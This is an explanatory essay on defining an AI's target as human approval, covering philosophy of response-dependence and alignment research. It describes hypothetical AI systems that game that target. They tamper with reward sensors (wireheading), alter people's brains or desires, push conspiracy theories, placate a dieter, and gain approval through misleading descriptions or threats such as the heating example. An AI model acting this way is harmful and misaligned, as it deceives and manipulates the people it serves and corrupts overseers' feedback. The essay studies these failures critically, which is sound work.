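# Defining an AI's Goal as Human Approval, and Whether Restricting It to Actual Approval Works

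## What it means to define an AI's goal by human approval

The designers of an artificial intelligence (AI) that acts on its own must decide what it should bring about, which is called its target. Some proposals define the target by people's reactions, so that the AI should bring about whatever people approve of, want or respond well to. The people whose reactions count are the AI's approvers. In 2001, Bill Hibbard suggested an AI that would act to produce many positive human emotions, which a trained recogniser would detect from faces, voices and body language. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later described an agent that takes whichever action its human overseer would rate highest. Companies now train chatbots partly on which of the chatbots' answers people say they prefer.

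Philosophers since Plato have asked whether a thing is good because someone approves of it, or whether people approve of it because it is good. The question has practical consequences when approval defines a machine's goal, because a machine that pursues approval will act differently from one that pursues whatever approval is a sign of.

### Telling an AI where to find out what is good

The obvious alternative is to write the goals down. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) considers a very capable machine with the goal of curing cancer. That goal doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people as test subjects. A programmer can add prohibitions, but the machine would still search for the nearest harmful route that nobody thought to forbid. Soares compares this difficulty to that of recognising cats in video. Hardly anyone could write a formal criterion for what a cat looks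 like, but programmers can train a system to recognise them from labelled examples.

Value learning applies the same indirection to goals. The designers tell the AI where to find out what is good instead of giving it a list of good things. A comment on the *value learning* page of the discussion forum LessWrong retells an illustration from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which someone writes a set of values on a piece of paper, seals it in an envelope, and gives an AI the goal of realising whatever the paper describes. The AI cannot see the paper and has to infer the values from clues. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) formalised the idea with an agent that starts with a pool of possible utility functions (rules that score outcomes) and a probability for each, then revises the probabilities as it observes more.

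What people say and do is the natural place to look for clues. But what the paper in the envelope describes stays the same whatever anyone says about it, and this feature is easy to lose when turning the thought experiment into a working system.

### Approval as evidence and approval as definition

Suppose a host wants to cook a soup that suits his guest, and she says that it is delicious. He can treat her praise as evidence that he has succeeded, but it can mislead him, because she may be saying it out of politeness, or have a cold and taste nothing. If he learns about the cold, he becomes less sure of the soup, although her words have not changed. If he knows that salt makes her ill, he may leave it out even though she would have praised the saltier soup.

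Another host treats the praise as the definition of success. For him, a good soup is whatever soup the guest calls delicious, so the cold gives him no reason to reconsider. When approval defines the target in this way, it cannot be wrong, because there is no separate standard for it to match.

*Superintelligence 21*, a summary for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, draws the same contrast for an AI whose owner keeps calling some of its actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner, which learns to get as much reward as it can, would perhaps come to aim at hearing the word as often as possible. A value learner would treat the word as evidence about something hidden, so tricking the owner into saying it more often would only make the evidence less reliable. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, makes the point with two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, the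 first computes 2 + 3. The second computes what it will itself display, so any number it shows is correct. An AI with the goal "do what I want" can resemble the second calculator. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI alters its programmer to want something plentiful, such as iron atoms.

One reader in the reading group doubted that the contrast would survive in a real system. The owner's shout of "Friendly!" causes an action to count as a positive example, so a learner could just as well conclude that causing the shout is the point. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give a mathematical model in which the doubt turns out to be half right. Their agent takes an action *a*, which leads to a state of the world *s*. A person looks at *s* and gives a reward equal to its true utility *u(s)*. The agent does not know the function *u*, and it sees only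 the reward *r* that reaches its sensors. It has two sets of beliefs. Call them *P*, about what will happen and which reward it will see, and *Q*, about which utility function is the true one. It rates an action by the utility it expects after learning from the reward:

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,r,u} P(s \mid a)\,P(r \mid s)\,Q(u \mid s, r)\,u(s)$$

The agent treats every reward as an accurate report of the state's utility, so once it has seen *r*, it considers possible only the utility functions for which *u(s)* = *r*. The expected utility of the state is then *r*, and the formula reduces to expected reward, although it appears to use approval as evidence. Such an agent has as much reason as any reward-maximiser to tamper with its own sensors, a behaviour researchers call wireheading.

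Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to allow only actions for which *P* and *Q* assign each reward the same probability. Take a chess-playing agent that can receive 1, 0 or −1 and does not yet know which positions win. If it rewires its sensor to always report 1, *P* gives that reward a probability of 1, while *Q* gives it one third, so the action is ruled out. They compare the restriction to looking for milk in the fridge. Deciding to look should not change how likely you think it is that there is milk, though seeing milk should. Someone who holds a picture of milk in front of their eyes while looking has decided in advance what they will see. Under this restriction, the reward drops out of the formula, and the agent rates states by its current beliefs about *u*.

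A designer who intends approval as evidence also needs to give the agent some way to check how the approval came about. Everitt and Hutter's check covers only interference by the agent. They assume that the reward otherwise equals the true utility, which is false when a guest expresses approval just to be polite.

### The parts of the definition

Philosophers call a definition response-dependent if it defines a property by the responses that specified beings have under specified conditions. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, sets out the general form and applies it to wrongness. For goodness it reads:

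> x is good if and only if approvers B, under conditions C, would respond to x with R.

Colour is the usual example of a property that depends on people's responses. On a common view, a thing is red because of how it looks to people in good light, whereas a square thing is square however it looks. Saying that something has a property "if and only if" people respond to it in a certain way doesn't settle whether the response makes it so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* recounts an example from Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others, but disagree about whether the gods' love makes the acts pious. A host who treats a guest's praise as evidence that the soup is good, rather than as what makes it good, sides with Socrates, even if the guest has never been wrong.

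Each letter in the schema stands for a decision. In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999) holds that something is a value if and only if people like us would tend to value it under ideal conditions. He lists the questions this leaves open: what attitude valuing is, what kind of thing can be a value, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence is a necessary truth or merely happens to hold.

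The definition has to specify whose approval counts. It could be the guest's alone or that of everyone at the table, who may disagree. Vallentyne accepts that some actions would then be neither permissible nor impermissible, provided there are not too many of them, but this gives little help to an AI that has to act. He also points out that the schema becomes empty if its author may invent the approvers. Even squareness would count as response-dependent, since one can imagine perfect square-detectors that respond to all and only square things. He suggests admitting only beings that actually exist as a useful constraint. In one of his formulations, Mark Johnston, who coined the term "response-dependence", instead required the response from all actual and possible subjects.

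When a guest approves of a soup, the response could be spoken praise, a smile, a number on a form, or a settled wish to have the soup again. Hibbard's proposal shows the problem with specifying the response but neglecting the approver. Its recogniser responds to outward signs of happiness, and Soares argues that the AI would mostly produce large numbers of easily made animatronic figures that mimic those signs. The definition must also specify the object of approval, because the guest may be judging the soup, the recipe or the whole evening. Vallentyne adds that the response has to be a response to features of the object. If the guest praises the soup only because of the wine she drank, her praise isn't evidence about the soup.

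The conditions might be that the guest is healthy and knows the ingredients. According to *Response-Dependence Theories*, an encyclopedia entry, it must be possible to specify the conditions independently, not just as whichever ones guarantee the right response. Conditions can also change the thing being judged. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a red chameleon on a green carpet in a dark room. An observer needs light to judge its colour, but the chameleon turns green in the light.

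The definition must also specify the world and the time from which it takes the attitudes. To philosophers, a possible world is a complete way that things could have been, and the actual world is the way things are. In one possible world the guest grew up eating chilli; in another she never came to dinner. Possible worlds don't have to exist anywhere to be useful for keeping track of what "would" and "could" refer to. An agent that compares two plans is in effect comparing two worlds, and the people in them may have different attitudes. A non-rigid definition judges each outcome by the attitudes people have in that outcome. Vallentyne imagines a world in which changes in the atmosphere have led people to approve of torture for fun. If the attitudes in that world decide what is permissible there, then torture for fun is permissible there, which he thinks is absurd as an objective judgement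 of the act. A rigid definition avoids this by judging every outcome, in any world, by one fixed set of attitudes.

The following notation separates the approver's mental state from the outcome being judged. Let A(h, o) be the approval that a person in mental state h gives to outcome o. Let h₁ be the guest's state tonight, when she is unused to chilli, and h₂ her state after a year in which she has come to love it. Suppose she would rate two soups as follows, on a scale out of ten:

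| | Mild soup | Hot soup |
|---|---|---|
| Guest tonight (h₁) | 7 | 2 |
| Guest after a year of chilli (h₂) | 4 | 9 |

The guest knows what is in the bowl each time and means what she says, so none of the four numbers is a mistake. Yet "serve the soup she approves of" means the mild soup in the first row and the hot soup in the second, and the instruction does not specify which row to use. A host who cared only about getting a high number would prefer the guest in the second row.

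### What attracts people to it, and what preferences leave out

One appeal of defining the goal by approval is that nobody has to write out a list of goods, which Soares thinks is nearly impossible. Everitt and Hutter note that people can easily give reward in proportion to their satisfaction even when the AI represents the world in a form its designers cannot read, which is when writing a utility function by hand is hardest.

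Defining goodness by approval also has a philosophical attraction. If goodness is what certain people would approve of, then facts about goodness are facts about psychology, and we don't need to posit further, mysterious moral facts. Lewis claims this advantage for his theory. The theory still allows people to be wrong about what is good, since they may not be in the conditions the definition specifies. It doesn't quite imply that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but Lewis admits that it comes "too close for comfort".

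Developers can also observe and record approval, which makes it usable in engineering. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how they use a dataset of stated preferences to fit a reward model, a learned function that predicts human ratings, and then train the AI to score highly on it. But no single kind of approval has all these advantages. Developers can record only the responses people give in their actual conditions. Using the responses people would give in ideal conditions allows for error in their actual ones, but nobody has a dataset of those ideal responses.

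Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to making preferences the target at all. In rational choice theory, a preference is only an ordering of two options. It may reflect a disposition to choose, a liking or a considered judgement, but it contains no information about the reasons behind it. People construct their preferences from richer values such as health, honesty or beauty. A host who knows only that his guest prefers one soup to another cannot tell whether she cares about the taste, her blood pressure or a memory of her grandmother's kitchen, so he cannot tell what she would think of a stew. Sometimes a person may have no ranking. One of their examples is someone choosing between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security without political freedom, and using A(h, o) here means assuming a number that she may not have.

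The objection seems strongest against using preferences to define an AI's goal. A bare ranking can still be useful as evidence, just as a thermometer reading is useful to a doctor who doesn't think health consists in having a certain temperature. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one value against another. For broader systems, they would replace preferences with standards suited to the AI's role, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. This proposal may still fall partly within the schema, because agreement is also a response, and one can still ask who has to agree, under what conditions and when.

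Preferences also change. When people change their minds because they have learned something, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI could partly cope by aiming at what a person would want if better informed. They think changes that leave a person no better informed are a harder problem, as when tastes drift or people adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment. An AI that serves a person's current preferences may end up shifting them. To prevent that, its designers would need to say which changes are legitimate, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is not obvious how to do so.

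## Gaining approval by changing the people who approve

A host who wants his guest to rate the soup highly can cook better soup or make her easier to please. If he only cares about the rating, he has no reason to prefer cooking better soup. Hibbard's proposal for an AI that promotes human happiness had the same weakness, which he eventually acknowledged.

### From smiles to brain surgery

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected written laws for robots because laws are always ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give machines an emotion instead. Engineers would train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness, then wire that ability into more intelligent ones, so that human happiness reinforced whatever behaviour had produced it. He saw that maximising average happiness might reinforce behaviour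 that killed unhappy people, so he thought a machine should value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children. But such a machine can still make people happier by altering them.

On a mailing list in 2003, Yudkowsky objected that Hibbard's machine could achieve its goal with a euphoria-inducing drug or enormous numbers of tiny mannequins. Hibbard (2003) replied that a machine this crude would not be intelligent, and that an intelligent one would develop a model of the world that connects happiness with a loving family, freedom and a meaningful vocation, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice pleased him but had never led him to think of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

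This tells us what the machine would know, but not why that knowledge would restrain it. If smiles reinforce its behaviour, learning that families make people smile gives it a reason to support families, and learning that a drug does so more reliably gives it a reason to use the drug. Hibbard presumably likes his wife's happy voice because it is a sign that she is well, whereas his machine would aim for the sign itself. He also complained that Yudkowsky's argument would count against any definition of values grounded in something observable. That seems roughly right, but it doesn't defend his own definition.

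The mannequins and the drug are different failures. A machine that counts a mannequin as a happy person has made a mistake that a better recogniser would correct. Hibbard made this argument when Yudkowsky wrote that his AI would fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Hibbard (2006) protested that Yudkowsky was attributing to him the faults of a US Army neural network experiment he had never proposed to copy, and added that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions more accurately than people do. Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, doubts that any set of training examples could teach a machine to classify cases that nobody had thought of. But he then supposes that the machine does agree with Hibbard about every human face. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it appears to work, but once it is powerful enough, it fixes their faces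 in permanent smiles.

By then Hibbard had revised the proposal. In the 2004 version, people's expressions of agreement would reinforce the machine's definition of happiness, and happiness would reinforce everything else. Yudkowsky answered that the machine could then manufacture things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms. Under the revision, people approve of a definition as well as an outcome, and the machine can tamper with either response.

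In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) accepted that his design was flawed because the AI would modify people to make it easier to give them "long-term life satisfaction", the measure he had adopted by 2008. Once he had admitted this, which he called the true error, he regarded the argument about smiling faces as moot. A drawing in his *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) shows an AI that earns rewards by helping a man, then operates on his brain so that he will reward it whether or not it helps him.

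The same problem arises when an agent seeks high ratings instead of smiles. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard considers an agent that predicts a future in detail and uses its model of each person in that future to estimate how they would rate their recent experience from 0 to 1. The agent tries to maximise the average rating. Because the ratings come from people as they will be in that future, the agent has a motive to give them values that are easier to satisfy. Hibbard's remedy is to take the ratings from people as they are when the agent starts.

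Averaging people's ratings also gives the agent a motive to change who belongs to the group. Suppose three people would give ratings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for an average of 0.6. If the average excludes the dead, the third person's death raises it to 0.85. Hibbard therefore counts a dead person's rating as 0, which in this case would lower the average to about 0.57. He also includes only people who exist when the agent starts, because the agent could otherwise gain by creating people who are easy to please.

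### The programmer who comes to want iron

*Morality as Fixed Computation* reduces the problem to four numbers. Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose principle of action is "Do what I want", and he assumes that its designers have avoided the cruder mistakes, such as a utility function satisfied by tiny copies of contented programmers. The programmer weakly wants X, which is hard to obtain. The AI could change him so that he strongly wants Y, which is easy to make. Iron atoms would do for Y because they are very stable. The AI scores the possibilities as follows:

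| | 20 units of X exist | 30 units of Y exist |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer weakly wants X | 20 | 0 |
| Programmer strongly wants Y | 0 | 60 |

Each number is a value of A(h, o), with the programmer's state in the row and the outcome in the column. The programmer starts in the top row. If the AI leaves him alone, the best it can do is to make X and score 20. If it leaves him alone and makes iron, it scores 0. If it changes him and makes X, it also scores 0. If it changes him and makes iron, it scores 60, so an AI that compares whole plans will do both. (A system that tried one change at a time and kept only the improvements would stay at 20, since either change alone brings the score down to 0. The danger comes from an AI that plans ahead.)

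The numbers fit a rule of one point per unit for a weak desire and two for a strong one. Under that rule, the AI could score 40 by making the programmer want X more strongly, because 20 units would then be worth two points each. It could score 30 by making him want iron instead, just as weakly. It gets to 60 by making him want iron strongly, which changes both the strength and the object of his desire.

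The altered programmer really wants iron, just as the guest really prefers the hot soup after a year of chilli, so nobody is mistaken or lying. But the programmer who gave the instruction rates a world full of iron at 0.

To state the problem generally, let a be an action, h_a the mental state in which it leaves the approver, and o_a the outcome it produces. The AI chooses the action that maximises

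$$A(h_a, o_a)$$

The action appears in both places. If the AI could not affect the approver, whose present state is h₀, it could only choose among actions that leave h₀ as it is. Those actions are a subset of the ones it has, so

$$\max_a A(h_a, o_a) \;\ge\; \max_{a:\,h_a = h_0} A(h_0, o_a)$$

Being able to change people therefore never lowers the best score the AI can get, and it raises that score whenever the AI can turn the approver into someone it can satisfy better. A more capable AI can bring about more mental states, which makes the problem worse.

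*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends this to a series of actions. In its model, each action can change both the world and the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates things. In one toy example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown them at −100. Seeing the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown more at +100. If the AI stops, he returns to his natural state.

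Suppose the AI adds up the ratings that Bob gives at each step. It loses 100 points the first time it shows him conspiracy theories, regains them the second time, and is 100 points ahead after the third. Over any period longer than two steps, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories every time. Nothing outside Bob's head changes in this example, so the AI's whole gain comes from changing him. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the example depends on the numbers they chose. But a larger initial loss would only delay the gain, because each later step would still add 100 points.

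An AI can also change people by less drastic means than surgery. In another of their examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

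### Why the obvious patches fail

Yudkowsky claims that nobody can patch the "Do what I want" design. One of several patches he considers is to make the AI ignore how strongly the programmer wants things, or to cap its score. Either change removes the reward for making desires stronger, but the AI still has a motive to replace a difficult desire with one it is almost certain to satisfy.

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the AI scores 1 if the programmer gets what he wants and 0 if he doesn't. He wants a cure for a disease, and the AI has a 0.7 chance of finding one. It also has a 0.98 chance of making him want iron atoms instead, after which it can supply them with probability 0.999. Its expected score from honest work is 0.7. From changing the programmer, it is

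$$0.98 \times 0.999 \approx 0.979$$

Even an AI that is better at medicine does best to keep the option of changing the programmer, as long as its search for a cure can fail and it would still have time to act. With a 0.99 chance of finding the cure, honest work would beat changing the programmer from the start. But the AI can do better by looking for the cure first and changing the programmer only if the search fails. That plan gives the weaker researcher about a 0.994 chance of approval and the stronger one about 0.9998, both higher than with honest work alone.

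Another patch is to forbid the AI to modify the programmer at all. Yudkowsky replies that the AI then could not talk to the programmer, because talking to people modifies them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) brings together research suggesting that even asking people what they want can affect their answer. People view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the probabilities are identical. They also express different preferences when choosing between options than when rating or pricing them. After making a choice, they often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less. An AI that asked the programmer to choose between two plans might therefore break the rule before carrying out either.

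Keeping the AI silent wouldn't help much, because almost any useful act also affects what people want. Kanwal and Tran report that hunger changes how impatient people are and how they judge risks, so an AI that feeds a hungry person also changes her. A ban on all such changes would allow the AI to do very little.

The designers might therefore permit conversation and meals but forbid particular methods, such as surgery, drugs and lies. The AI would still score higher if it altered the programmer, so it would have a motive to search for methods the list doesn't forbid, including indirect ones. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment in which simple automated agents encouraged cooperation between selected pairs of people in a network, and cooperation increased across the whole group. The result was benign, but it suggests that an AI could influence the programmer through the people around him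 without addressing him. Hibbard's objection to laws for robots applies here, because a list of forbidden methods is a set of laws in which the AI has a motive to look for loopholes.

A list could work well for a system that has only a few ways of affecting anyone, all of which its designers understand, but Yudkowsky has in mind a superintelligence, which would be better than its designers at finding what they had missed. The failure of these patches doesn't show that every patch must fail, and one commenter on the post proposed taking the programmer's values from before the AI started running. The patches that Yudkowsky rejects leave the AI trying to maximise A(h_a, o_a) and only block some of the ways of doing it.

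### The two calculators

Yudkowsky thinks the problem is the question the AI tries to answer. He compares two calculators, one that works out what 2 + 3 is and one that works out what it will itself display. If a circuit fault makes the first display 6, its answer is wrong. If a technician rewires the second to always display 0, its answer is still correct, because 0 is what it displays. An AI that changes the programmer's desires and then satisfies them is like the second calculator, because changing the desires also changes what counts as a correct answer.

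*Morality as Fixed Computation* compares people to the first calculator. We don't think a future is good just because our brains in that future want something and that thing exists. If we did, we would be glad to have someone make us want something easy to provide. Yudkowsky thinks that when people wonder what they should do, they are asking something closer to how they can protect their friends or how everyone can have more fun. Altering someone's brain might stop him from asking how to protect his friends, but it would not make them safer.

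People cannot state this question in full. Yudkowsky imagines that the first calculator wants to build an AI to answer its question. The question is extremely complicated and the calculator cannot print it out, so the AI will have to look for it in the calculator's transistors, the only place it exists. As a shortcut, the designer could give the AI a point whenever it provides something the calculator asks for. But this would give the AI a reason to rewrite the transistors instead of just reading them, because it could earn points by making the calculator ask for something else.

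A commenter on *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics*, Yudkowsky's follow-up post, pointed out a difference between arithmetic and morality. Anyone who doubts a calculator's answer to 19 × 103 can lay out 103 rows of 19 pebbles and count them, but anyone who doubts their answer to a moral question can only examine their own judgement. This doesn't rescue "Do what I want", since a goal can allow for mistakes even if nobody has a second way of detecting them. But the comparison with arithmetic does make the idea of a fixed moral question look more secure than it is. The lack of a second check also makes the altered programmer a poor safeguard, because if he examined his own judgement after the change, he would find that iron atoms were exactly what he wanted.

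### People who change their own tastes

Another commenter doubted that people refuse to make their desires easier to satisfy. Ascetics seem to make theirs easier to satisfy when they train themselves to be content with very little. The commenter also asked whether anyone would turn down a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake and a milkshake taste like vegetable juice.

A reply in the same discussion distinguished between means and final ends. On this view, ascetics change only what they want as a means, not what they want for its own sake. Someone who wants peace of mind may decide that possessions are a poor way of getting it and learn not to want them. The programmer who comes to want iron, by contrast, has acquired a new final end. Psychologists also have evidence for something like this distinction. According to Kanwal and Tran, people often keep their goals but change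 how they pursue them.

The reply doesn't fit the pill very well, because the pill changes people's liking for milkshakes, which they usually enjoy for their own sake and not as a means to something else. Taking it could still be sensible. Kanwal and Tran distinguish several layers of preference, from immediate wants to lasting values, including preferences about which motives should guide one's actions. A person who cares about her health may wish that her appetites agreed with it, and so take the pill to bring an immediate want into line with her more settled preferences. It seems to matter that she approves beforehand of the whole future in which she likes vegetable juice, whereas the programmer never approved in that way of coming to love iron.

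This answers the objection in ordinary cases, but the answer depends on whether the person asked for the change, and the AI's score leaves that out. A(h_a, o_a) records only how she rates the outcome after the change, so it is the same whether she asked for the change or the AI imposed it. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that a different story about Bob, with the same mathematics, can make the AI's influence seem desirable. Suppose the AI had made him exercise, which he hated at first and then came to love. The ratings could still be −100 and +100, though many people would be glad to have had such help.

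People can also choose to change their final ends. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count acts of will and personal transformations among the changes that leave a person no better informed. The commenter who distinguished means from ends suspected that people often convince themselves that a means is a final end, and thought this would be very difficult to test. The commenter also wondered what would happen if people could make limited changes to their final ends. Someone might come to dislike the parts of himself that resemble his opponents, including his empathy for them. If he suppressed those parts, he could become an extremist, which his earlier self would never have chosen.

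Designers who want to allow for cases like the ascetic's might let the AI change people only when they ask to be changed, but the AI would then have an incentive to get them to ask.

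## Approval given in error or for the wrong reasons, and the appeal to better conditions

An AI can win approval for a bad outcome without changing people's tastes or values. The guest who would rate the mild soup at 7 and the hot soup at 2 may choose the hot one because the menu calls it mild, or because the host has promised her money for liking it. She may have enjoyed the soup until he asked her about it. Or she may like it while everyone else at the table hates it. A common reply is to count only the approval people would give under better conditions.

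### Approving of a mistaken description

When the guest picks the hot soup from the misleading menu, she gives it a 7, her rating for the soup she expects, but A(h₁, hot soup) is still 2. Let b be the outcome a person believes she is judging and o the one she will get. An AI that collects ratings in advance receives A(h, b), so it gains from making b attractive, whatever o is.

The AI can benefit from her mistakes without lying. Suppose it shows her a hundred plans that all deserve a 5, and her guesses are off by up to 2 points in either direction. The plan she rates highest will probably get close to 7, only because she overrated it. Collecting her ratings after a plan is carried out would help with chilli, which she can taste, but not with a slow poison, which she might not notice before giving her rating.

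People can also be wrong about themselves. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a man who believes he wants to outlaw green shoes out of kindness. A printout of his emotions would show him a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind. In the page's second example, a man wants revenge on the Capulets, but a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations would dissuade him. Neither man has a false belief about shoes or Capulets that an accurate label could correct.

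### The demon who demands admiration

One philosophical tradition, going back at least to Franz Brentano in 1889, holds that a thing is valuable if it is fitting to favour it, meaning that there are reasons to admire, desire or approve of it. This is more demanding than counting approval, because the approval has to be justified, but it still faces the "wrong kind of reasons" problem. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2004) examine this problem in *The Strike of the Demon*. In an example they take from Roger Crisp, a demon will inflict severe pain on you unless you prefer a certain saucer of mud. You then have an excellent reason to prefer the mud, even though it is worthless. In their own version, the demon demands that people admire him.

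The designers of an approval-seeking AI could try to detect approval that people fake out of fear, but the demon wants real admiration. A frightened person who manages to feel it isn't lying, and she may know everything about him.

It is hard to exclude the wrong reasons by requiring that the reason for an attitude come from its object and not from the benefits of having the attitude. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen take this distinction from Derek Parfit. It seems to exclude preferring the mud because the preference protects you, since that reason isn't about the mud. But any fact about the attitude can be restated as a fact about the object. If preferring the mud would save you from pain, then the mud has the property of being such that preferring it would save you from pain. One could dismiss this property as artificial because it has no effects of its own, but the demon's readiness to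 punish people is as real as any of his other features. Vallentyne's requirement that people respond to features of the thing they are judging doesn't exclude that readiness either.

An AI whose overseer rates its conduct could be in the demon's position. If the AI controls the heating and would turn it off after a low rating, that disposition is a feature of what the overseer is judging.

Parfit and Allan Gibbard would say that the demon gives people a reason to want to admire him, or to try to, but no reason to admire him. In Gibbard's example, one of Cleopatra's courtiers has good reason to be angry when she orders an unjust execution, but also good reason to want not to be angry, because anger is dangerous for him. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen find no argument for this view beyond an intuition they don't share. If an action's useful effects are reasons to do it, they ask, why shouldn't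 an attitude's useful effects be reasons to have it? AI designers don't need to settle this dispute, because on either view an AI that counts approvals gains from threatening people.

Under the proposal that Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen find most attractive, the consideration that justifies an attitude must also be the ground on which the person holds it. Someone who came to admire the demon would presumably do so for his power or cunning. His threat would justify her admiration, but she wouldn't admire him for the threat, so it would not count. They think this works reasonably well in most cases, but it seems to fail in some special cases, and they doubt that the problem has a fully general solution. A designer who adopted the proposal would have to find out why people approve, which a rating out of ten doesn't reveal.

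### Attitudes that vanish when tested

Suppose the guest is enjoying her soup when the host asks what she thinks of it. She starts to taste it critically, and her pleasure disappears. She now says truthfully that she doesn't like it, although she did a moment ago.

Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), analyses cases with this structure. Philosophers used to define dispositions with a simple formula:

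> At time t, x is disposed to respond to s with r if and only if x would respond with r if s happened to it at t.

A fragile glass, for instance, is one that would break if struck. Lewis credits C. B. Martin with refuting the formula and adds his own example. A sorcerer likes a fragile glass that is identical to the others from its production line. He does nothing to it, but he has resolved to cast a spell making it unbreakable the instant anything strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, yet it is as fragile as the others. Lewis calls a disposition "finkish" if testing for it would make it go away.

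A lack of a disposition can be finkish too, when testing for the disposition creates it. A guest with no opinion of the soup may form one because the host asks. In both cases, the host wants to know A(h, o), but the answer gives A(h_q, o), where h_q is the guest's state after the question. The question changes her attitude even though nobody intended it to.

Lewis repairs the formula by including the property that underlies the disposition. The glass has some property B, perhaps part of its molecular structure, that would combine with a blow to break it. It is fragile because it would break if something struck it *and* it kept B for long enough. Similarly, the guest likes the soup if she would say so when asked, provided that whatever underlies her present liking remained. That gives the right answer about the guest, but the host cannot carry out this test, because his question removes the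 basis of her liking. He would have to infer her attitude from other evidence, such as whether she takes a second bowl when nobody is asking.

### Approvers who disagree

Vallentyne allows for a limited category of acts that are neither permissible nor impermissible because the approvers disagree, and gives a form of affirmative action as an example. He thinks common sense may be mistaken in expecting every act to be one or the other.

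With many approvers, most acts could be approved by some people and not by others. Suppose each person has a 0.9 chance of approving of a plan, independently of the others. The chance that everyone approves is about 0.35 for ten people and about 0.005 for fifty. Real people influence one another and share a culture, so they agree more often than this. Still, an AI that served a whole country would probably find very few plans that everyone approved of. A majority vote would settle more cases, but the designers would have to justify the voting rule, which the approvers may also disagree about.

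Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes two ways in which disagreement threatens dispositional theories. If a thing must elicit a certain response from everyone to be a value, there may be no values at all. If it need only elicit the response from some people, there is only value for me and value for you, and two people who argue about whether something is good are talking past each other. Egan proposes a relativist theory on which value judgements are *de se*, meaning that they are thoughts about oneself as oneself, such as "I am hungry". Two people who think this are in one sense thinking the same thing, though it may be true of only one of them. In a similar way, Egan hopes to keep a common subject matter for people whose dispositions differ. This might explain how they can disagree, but someone who has to make a single choice for both of them must still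 decide what to choose.

### Extrapolated volition

The usual reply to these cases is to appeal to idealised approval. Loeb (1995) traces theories of this type to the intuitions that what is good for a person must have some connection with what motivates her, and that it shouldn't depend on motivations she has only because she is mistaken or poorly informed. Full-information theories are therefore based on what would motivate her if she knew the facts. Some philosophers add further conditions; Vallentyne mentions approvers who are also fully rational and benevolent. Requiring benevolence would help to exclude approval of cruelty, but a designer who requires it has already decided, without consulting the approvers, that benevolence is good.

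Yudkowsky's version is called extrapolated volition. Arbital introduces it with a friend who asks you to bring her orange juice from the fridge. You find only lemonade, so you bring that, because you think she would want it if she knew what was in the fridge. You have extrapolated her decision from better information. The full theory extrapolates in three directions: knowing more facts, considering more arguments, and understanding oneself better, with perhaps more self-control. If E(h) is the state that a person in state h would reach in this way, the approval that counts is

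$$A(E(h), o)$$

According to Arbital, people who ask what is right are asking for the result of a very complicated logical function. The function starts from what they value now and takes into account the arguments that would change their minds. Its result is a constant for each person at a given moment, but nobody can calculate it, so everyone remains uncertain about what is right. Arbital compares this to counting apples. A pill that makes you see seven apples where there are six doesn't add an apple, and a pill that makes you want to kill people doesn't make killing right. If a trustworthy AI worked out that you would stop wanting to eat cows after thinking about it for long enough, you would have learned something about whether it is right to eat them. (Arbital treats this as a theory of what "right" means, and keeps it separate from *coherent* extrapolated volition, a proposal for what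 a very advanced AI should pursue.)

The function has to distinguish valid arguments from anything that merely changes people's minds. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of a rotating spiral of pixels that hacks the brain of anyone who looks at it. Arbital leaves the distinction to standards that the people themselves would endorse.

### Ord's question about Mary

*Morality as Fixed Computation* began as a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had tried to summarize Yudkowsky's view as the claim that "I should X" means "I would attempt to X if I were fully informed." Yudkowsky rejected the summary because he took "should" to refer to the answer to a fixed question, not to a prediction about what one would do.

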